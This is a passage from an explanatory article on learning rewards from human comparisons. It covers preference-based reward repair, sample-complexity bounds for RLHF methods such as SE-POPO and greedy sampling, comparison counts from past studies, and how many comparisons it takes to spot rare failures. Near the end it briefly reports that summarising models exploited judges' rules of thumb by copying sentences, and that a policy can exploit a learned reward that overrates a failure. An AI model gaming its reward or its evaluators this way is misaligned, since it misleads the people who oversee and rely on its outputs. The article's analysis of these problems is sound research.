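| With a reward from a language model | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| With a reward learned from demonstrations | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The comparisons-only method in this table is MRN, one of the methods that UBP2 was tested against.

Five volunteers also gave 400 answers for a window-opening task, and the residual method again learned faster than PEBBLE. The screen showed each clip's total reward as a guide, so the volunteers weren't relying only on their own judgment. Policies trained in simulation were also tested on a physical robot arm. After 800,000 training steps, those trained with the residual method picked up a block and moved it to a target in 95% of attempts, while those trained with PEBBLE never did. On the two easier tasks,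 the final difference was only 5 percentage points. A program supplied the answers for all three robot-arm tasks.

### How good does the proxy have to be?

Inverse reward design assumes that the proxy works nearly perfectly in training, so a careless designer can mislead the robot. When the training map included the lava route, writing *a* cut the probability of *b* to 0.1%. If Alice had not noticed the robot driving through the lava, one comparison in favour of the detour would raise the probability of *b* to only 12%, and a second comparison would raise it to 95%.

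Proxies like those in the four PBRR environments violate the assumption because they produce bad behaviour in the environment where the agent trains. PBRR can start from such a proxy because it doesn't treat the proxy's behaviour as evidence of what the designer wants.

PBRR still needs a proxy that contains some information. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the proxy with a random neural network in the gridworld, PBRR didn't reach near-optimal performance, and they recommend learning from scratch in such cases. Cao and colleagues' method, however, still worked on their robot tasks with random values as the known reward, and it reached 100% success with a handwritten reward whose sign they had reversed. A reversed reward is as informative as the original to a network that receives it as an input and can learn to invert it. The random case is harder to reconcile with the PBRR result.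 One possible explanation is that comparisons alone already provide much of the information needed for the robot tasks, so the correction can outweigh a useless starting reward.

Underestimates were less of a problem for PBRR than one might expect from its loss. It repaired a gridworld proxy that penalised three of the nine tomatoes, though it needed more answers. In a single round, it also repaired a traffic proxy that lacked the reward for speed. In a third test, the researchers cut the penalty for critical pandemic cases to a twentieth. This proxy fits their definition of an optimistic one, because a smaller penalty can only raise the reward, though they call it pessimistic.

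PBRR also needs a reference policy, which doesn't have to be good. Randomly initialised reference policies worked about as well as the original ones, and the researchers conclude that the reference policy's coverage matters more than its performance. But with a random reference, the theorem for C₁ = 0 guarantees only a policy no worse than random. If Alice's reference policy always crosses as many lava cells as the policy it is compared with, coverage is inadequate and the repair leaves the lava weight at zero.

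## How many comparisons are needed

One comparison was enough to determine Alice's lava weight, because the robot had only three candidate rewards and the two routes differed in lava. The pandemic experiment used 6,241 simulated answers in every round. Sample complexity results describe how these numbers depend on the problem. For a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, a typical theorem gives a number of data points that is enough for a method to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy within ε of the best.

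### Answers, trajectories and computation

A data point can be an interaction with the environment or a question to a person. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) call the number of interactions "sample complexity" and the number of questions "query complexity". Neither number includes computation.

These counts can differ by orders of magnitude. In Christiano et al.'s 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Dueling RL limits the number of answers, but its search over pairs of policies is too slow for all but tiny problems. Simulated interactions are usually much easier to get than human answers, so the numbers below are counts of answers unless otherwise noted.

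### The least that could be enough

A comparison has two possible answers, so 19 comparisons can produce at most 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, different combinations of answers. A robot therefore needs at least 20 comparisons to identify one reward among a million. If the reward has ten weights that can each take 100 values, the minimum is 67.

Alice's mistakes raise this floor. If every question has a return gap of 1, she picks the better route 73% of the time and each answer carries at most 0.16 bits of information. The floor for a million rewards then rises from 20 questions to about 125. Letting her choose from more options lowers the floor, since a choice among five can carry up to 2.3 bits. The robot may also not need to learn the full reward, as two perfect answers could in principle identify the best of four routes.

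More precision also requires more comparisons. If one route is better than another by only 0.1, Alice picks it 52.5% of the time. The robot needs about 1,600 answers before the 2.5-point excess over 50% is twice its standard error. Halving the gap quadruples the number of answers needed, which is why 1/ε² appears in so many of the bounds.

### From regret to a number of answers

Many of the theorems for learners that choose their own comparisons bound regret, and a simple conversion turns regret into a count. Suppose cumulative regret after T rounds is at most κd√T, as in Dueling RL with known dynamics, where d is the number of features and κ the curvature constant. The average regret per round is then κd/√T. If the learner stops and picks one of its past policies at random, that average is also the policy's expected shortfall. Setting it equal to ε gives

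T = (κd/ε)².

With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 250,000 answers if κ is 5 and 225 million if κ is 150. In the running example, κ is 5 when the largest return gap is 1, and 150 when the largest gap is 5.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compare their count with that of Wang's team. The table lists both with the converted bound, again for d = 10 and ε = 0.1.

| Method | Order of the count | κ = 5 | κ = 150 |
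|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling RL, converted from regret | κ²d²/ε² | 250,000 | 225 million |
| Randomised exploration (Schlaginhaufen and colleagues) | κd³/ε² | 500,000 | 15 million |
| Reduction to ordinary reinforcement learning (Wang and colleagues) | κ²d³/ε² | 2.5 million | 2.25 billion |

These numbers leave out constant factors and logarithms, which can be large, so they don't predict how many answers a particular problem will need. They are also upper bounds, so that many answers are enough for the hardest problem the theorem allows, but a given problem may need fewer. Saha's lower bound on regret, √(dT), converts in the same way to d/ε², which is 1,000 answers here, so even the number needed in the worst case could lie anywhere in a wide range. On Cartpole, a far easier problem, 150 comparisons were enough.

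### When one option wins almost every time

κ grows like e^R when R, the largest possible return gap, is large. Chen and colleagues point out that large gaps are common for language models, for example when a question has a single correct answer. Every earlier bound they found for methods that collect comparisons during training grew exponentially with R, and some researchers had conjectured that this was unavoidable.

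Suppose the robot has to determine whether the dirt path is better than the corner of the lawn by comparing each with a third route. The number of comparisons it needs depends heavily on which third route is used.

| Opponent | Dirt path wins | Corner wins | Comparisons needed per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava route | 99.995% | 99.988% | 110,000 |
| Full lawn | 99.3% | 98.2% | 760 |
| Corner of the lawn | 73% | 50% | 15 |

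The last column gives the number of comparisons at which the difference between the two win rates is twice its standard error. In the last row, only the dirt path needs testing, because the corner has an even chance against itself. If a learner always compares its newest policy with a poor one, the newest policy soon wins nearly every time and the learner learns little more.

The method that Chen's team proposes, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent at intervals:

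1. It starts with the reference policy as the opponent.
2. For a fixed number of rounds, it compares its current policy with this opponent. It explores by favouring policies that might have a high win rate, not ones that might have a high reward.
3. The policy that comes out of these rounds becomes the next opponent.
4. It repeats the process about R times and returns the last policy.

If the opponent is far below the best policy, the best policy almost always beats it. The learner can't yet find the best policy, but it can find one that wins nearly as often. To win that often, the new policy must be better than the opponent by at least a constant amount. The new policy then becomes the opponent, and after about R such steps the opponent is close enough to the best policy for the learner to infer differences in reward from differences in win rate.

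The resulting count is of order dR⁷ log|𝓡|/ε², where |𝓡| is the number of candidate rewards. The R⁷ factor is still large. A method whose regret contains a factor of e^R has a factor of e^(2R) in its sample count. At R = 10, e^(2R) is 485 million and R⁷ is 10 million, but at R = 5, e^(2R) is 22,000 and R⁷ is 78,000. The main theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, that the KL penalty shrinks as the number of rounds grows, and that the best policy is not too far from the reference policy.

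Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version of SE-POPO on a language model with 8 billion parameters, using a reward model as the judge. After three rounds, its win rate on new prompts was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO, an earlier exploration method, and 72.4% for direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, and here it explored only through its own randomness. The win rates differed by about one percentage point, although the gap between the theoretical bounds is exponential. A separate test supports the reasoning about opponents more directly. When DPO drew every second response from the original model, its rewards hardly changed between the second and third rounds, but they kept improving when both responses came from the current model.

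#### Exploring the wrong comparisons

Li and Yan (2025) show in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that some earlier methods can actually need exponentially many comparisons, so the exponential bounds are not just a weakness of the proofs. In their first example, one option is worth 1 and two others are worth 0. The learner measures its uncertainty relative to the good option. It is unsure about both bad options, so its optimism leads it to compare them with each other. This doesn't show how either compares with the good option, so the learner stays uncertain and keeps making the same comparison.

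This learner has at least a 16% chance of staying ½ or more below the best achievable objective for e^(r/β)/2 rounds, where r is the assumed upper limit on rewards and β is the weight on the KL penalty. For r = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan note that OpenAI's InstructGPT worked best with β around 0.01 or 0.02. With r still at 1 and β at 0.02, the formula gives more than 10²¹ rounds.

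A second example shows that comparing every new policy with a fixed, poor reference policy can also fail, for the reason given in the table of opponents. Their own method compares each policy with the one from the previous round, as the methods of Wu and Sun and of Schlaginhaufen's team do, and measures uncertainty relative to the current policy. Its regret is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with factors that are only polynomial in the reward range and the number of options. The same conversion as before gives on the order of 1/ε^(β+2) comparisons. For ε = 0.1, that is 100 at β = 0 and 1,000 at β = 1, ignoring the other factors.

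Li and Yan conjecture that avoiding exponential factors requires a slower rate. SE-POPO's 1/ε² rate doesn't contradict this, because SE-POPO lets β shrink towards zero. Li and Yan analyse a fixed list of options with no prompts or states, so their analysis doesn't cover a robot that has to find its routes.

### Asking only when the robot is unsure

Wang and colleagues take an existing reinforcement learning algorithm and place an interface between it and the person. The algorithm asks for a reward after each trajectory, as if a simulator were supplying it, and the interface decides whether to involve the person:

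1. At the start, it runs a random policy once and keeps the trajectory as a fixed point of comparison.
2. When the algorithm asks about a new trajectory, the interface checks whether all the rewards that are still plausible roughly agree on the gap between this trajectory and the fixed one.
3. If they agree, it returns that gap as the reward and asks nobody.
4. If they disagree, it has the person compare the two trajectories many times, converts the win rate into a gap through the link function, and discards the rewards that don't fit.

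Learning from comparisons takes the same number of practice runs as the original algorithm, if that algorithm tolerates small errors in its rewards. The number of human answers depends on how hard the reward is to learn, not on how long the algorithm practises. If a human were asked about every trajectory, the number of answers would grow with the number of practice runs, and training would stop each time to wait for an answer.

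With d features, roughly d different trajectories cause a disagreement, and each needs about dκ²/ε₀² repeated comparisons, where ε₀ is the error allowed in the reward. For d = 3, κ = 5 and ε₀ = 0.1, Alice would have to answer the same question 7,500 times for each trajectory. The theorem treats her answers as independent, but she would probably remember what she said the first time. A developer could ask 7,500 different people instead, but they would all need to have the same reward. The fixed trajectory also comes from a random policy, so it may well be a poor choice for comparison. If it crosses lava, for example, most of the answers will be nearly certain.

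### Comparisons collected in advance

Often the comparisons already exist and the learner can't ask for more. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a polynomial number of comparisons is enough to compete with any target policy the data cover. Their method extends the pessimism of Zhu and colleagues from linear rewards to general reward models and unknown dynamics. Its confidence set contains every reward whose likelihood is close to the maximum.

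The number of comparisons needed depends on a coverage coefficient C, which compares how wrong a candidate reward can be about the target policy with how wrong it is, on average, about the pairs in the data. For linear rewards, the fitted gaps have a typical error of about κ√(d/n) after n comparisons, so the error on the target policy is at most about C times that. Bringing this bound down to ε takes on the order of C²κ²d/ε² comparisons. If the data cover the target policy ten times less well, C is ten times larger and the count is a hundred times larger.

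Zhan and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that learning from comparisons can require better coverage than learning from observed rewards. An example suggests why. Suppose every route in the data that crosses a red cell also crosses a blue one. A robot that sees the reward of each step learns the value of both cells, but one that sees only Alice's comparisons of whole routes learns just their sum, which isn't enough on a map where it can cross one without the other.

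Comparing single actions instead of whole trajectories can reduce the number of comparisons needed. In this version of the method, people judge two actions by how good the outcome would be if the agent acted optimally afterwards, which is close to the regret model of Knox's team. The number of comparisons then depends on the largest loss from one bad action rather than on the largest gap between whole trajectories. If returns differ by up to 10 but no single action loses more than 2, the curvature factor falls from 22,000 to about 10. However, the theorem also assumes that the best action usually stands out from the rest.

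The main weakness of these guarantees is that finding the policy with the best worst-case performance is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest an approximation for practical use. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a method that is efficient in both data and computation with general reward models, but it still requires the data to cover the relevant trajectories.

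#### Collecting them in rounds

A learner can need far fewer comparisons if it collects new ones from its improved policy. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse this for language models trained with DPO. The first batch comes from the reference policy and gives a rough estimate of the target. Responses from the updated policy are closer to the target and so cover it better, which makes the next batch more informative.

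Let R now be the largest reward divided by the KL weight β, and let C be the worst coverage of the target by any policy within distance R of it. Using only data from the reference policy takes at least order C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. Collecting data in rounds takes the larger of R²/ε² and C ln(R/ε) comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. C can be as large as about e^R, so with rewards of at most 1 and β = 0.1, R is 10 and C can reach about 22,000.

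| Tolerance ε | All data from the reference policy | Data collected in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 million | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 220 million | 1 million |

The tolerance here is the distance between the learned policy's parameters and those of the best policy under the true reward with the KL penalty included, not a loss of true return. The rates also leave out large factors. With ten features, the factors stated in the theorem multiply the size of each batch by more than 280,000, even when rewards are at most 1. If rewards can be larger, there is a further factor of κ². Comparing the two columns is therefore more useful than reading either one alone.

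With either approach, if the reference policy produces a good response once in 22,000 attempts, a learner that starts from it will usually need about that many attempts to see one. Kim, Yun and colleagues also describe a method that avoids this wait by adding responses chosen by experimental design to those from the current policy. It needs only two rounds and on the order of dR²/ε² comparisons, a number that does not depend on C, but it measures distance differently and requires a calculation for every possible prompt.

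### Why a KL penalty makes learning look faster

Some recent bounds replace 1/ε² with 1/ε. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove such a bound for comparisons collected in advance, and a regret bound of order log T for comparisons collected during training. Their learner fits the preferences and follows the best policy for that fit, without optimism or pessimism.

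These results bound how far the learner falls short of the best possible value of an objective, the true reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Without the KL penalty, an error of 0.1 in the reward can make the learner switch completely to an option that is 0.1 worse. With the penalty, the same error only shifts some probability between options, and a small shift away from the best policy lowers the objective very little. The shortfall is at most about 1/β times the average squared error in the reward. Squared error falls like 1/n, so the shortfall does too.

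The penalty also keeps the best policy close to the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was. The bounds contain this number as a factor. For Bradley–Terry answers collected in advance, Wu and colleagues prove that

(6/β) × e^(2/β + 1) × C × ln(N/δ)/ε

comparisons are enough, where N is the number of candidate rewards and C is 1 if the data come from the reference policy. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this gives:

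| β | Largest increase in a response's probability | Sufficient comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 200,000 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 3 million |
| 0.2 | 150 times | 3 billion |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 130 trillion |

At β = 1, a standard inequality shows that the untrained reference policy is already within 0.125 of the best penalised value, so achieving a tolerance of 0.125 requires no comparisons. At the much smaller values of β that developers use, the exponential factor outweighs the gain from having 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

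The regret of order log T has a similar factor of e^(1/β). It counts only the learned policy's shortfall, not that of the reference policy, which supplies the second response in each round. Wu and colleagues compared their greedy learner with optimistic ones in small simulations with six options and β = 1. All learned at about the same rate, but the greedy learner had slightly higher regret.

### How many comparisons developers have used

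Developers have trained useful systems on far fewer comparisons than most of these formulas suggest. However, they used neural networks, and the simple counts in terms of d don't apply to those.

| Year | Task | Comparisons | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Simulated backflip (Christiano and colleagues) | 900 | People |
| 2017 | One Atari game (Christiano and colleagues) | 5,500 | People |
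| 2019 | Continuing text in a given style (Ziegler and colleagues) | 5,000 | People |
| 2019 | Summarising text (Ziegler and colleagues) | 60,000 | People |
| 2025 | Opening a window with a robot arm (Cao and colleagues) | 400 | Five volunteers |
| 2025 | Cartpole (Schlaginhaufen and colleagues) | At most 150 | A program |
| 2025 | Pandemic policy (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | 6,241 per round | A program |

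The rows don't use the same unit. In the 2019 work, a person picked the best of four responses, which can carry twice as much information as a choice between two. The pandemic answers reused the same few runs many times. Cao's and Hatgis-Kessell's teams both started from a written reward. The numbers are much larger for general-purpose chatbots. In 2023, Meta reported more than a million human comparisons for its Llama 2 models.

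Answers from a program and answers from a person differ in value. On the Atari games, Christiano's team found that human answers often did about as well as 40% fewer answers computed from the true reward. A program's answers also cost almost nothing, so studies that use them have less reason to limit how many they collect. The tests of SE-POPO took every label from a reward model. They show which method uses that model's judgments better, but how many human answers SE-POPO would save is still unknown.

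The small counts also come from tasks where success is easy to recognise. The researchers could watch the backflip, or read off the game's score, and stop when the result was good enough. With 60,000 comparisons, Ziegler's summarising models learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the original text. The human judges liked the results, but Ziegler's team suspected the judges were relying on simple rules of thumb. More of the same judgments would have reinforced the copying.

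### What a single number takes for granted

A claim that aligning some system "needs N comparisons" therefore depends on much more than the arithmetic.

Asking how many comparisons are needed assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, and nearly all the bounds above make this assumption explicitly. When Alice's robot had no grass sensor, more answers made it more certain of the wrong weight, so no number of comparisons would have been enough.

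The model of how people answer comparisons also has to be right. Wang and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons may not identify the best policy if the link function is unknown, even when there are only two possibilities for it. Most bounds also treat answers as independent, which overstates the evidence when many people share a misconception.

N also depends on where the trajectories come from. In Kim, Yun and colleagues' example, changing the source of the data changed N by a factor of 22 at one tolerance and 220 at another. N is infinite for a route that never appears in the data and shares no features with the routes that do.

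Most theorems then assume that training finds a nearly optimal policy for the fitted reward. Real training may stop early or, as in the glucose task, get worse as it continues. More comparisons can't fix a planner that fails to find the best route even under a good reward.

Finally, the theorem bounds only the average gap between a policy and the best one. Suppose a policy is perfect except that one trajectory in 10,000 ends in an accident that reduces the reward by 100. Its average loss is 0.01, so it meets a tolerance of 0.01. Whether that is acceptable depends on the accident, but the theorem does not distinguish this policy from one that loses 0.01 on every trajectory.

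### Finding a failure that occurs once in 10,000 trajectories

If one in 10,000 trajectories contains the failure and people compare random pairs, the chance that n pairs contain no failure is (1 − 1/10,000)^(2n), since each pair has two trajectories. This chance drops to 5% when n is about 15,000. People therefore need about 15,000 comparisons, or about 125 hours at half a minute each, for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least ten times, they need about 79,000 comparisons.

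One comparison that includes the failure isn't enough, because a single answer among 15,000 has little effect on the fitted reward and doesn't show how much worse the failure is than an ordinary run.

A targeted search can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. If it finds situations in which the failure occurs once in 100 trajectories, about 150 pairs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it. A simulator could also produce 30,000 trajectories, from which a filter could select the few hundred most unusual to show people. If the filter doesn't recognise this kind of failure as unusual, however, nobody will see it.

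Training can also act as a search, as it does in Preference-Based Reward Repair. If the learned reward overrates the failure, a policy trained on it may produce the failure on almost every run. So 15,000 clean comparisons of an old policy's trajectories support the conclusion that the old policy fails less than once in 10,000 runs, but they don't guarantee the same for a new policy, which may reach states the old one almost never reached.
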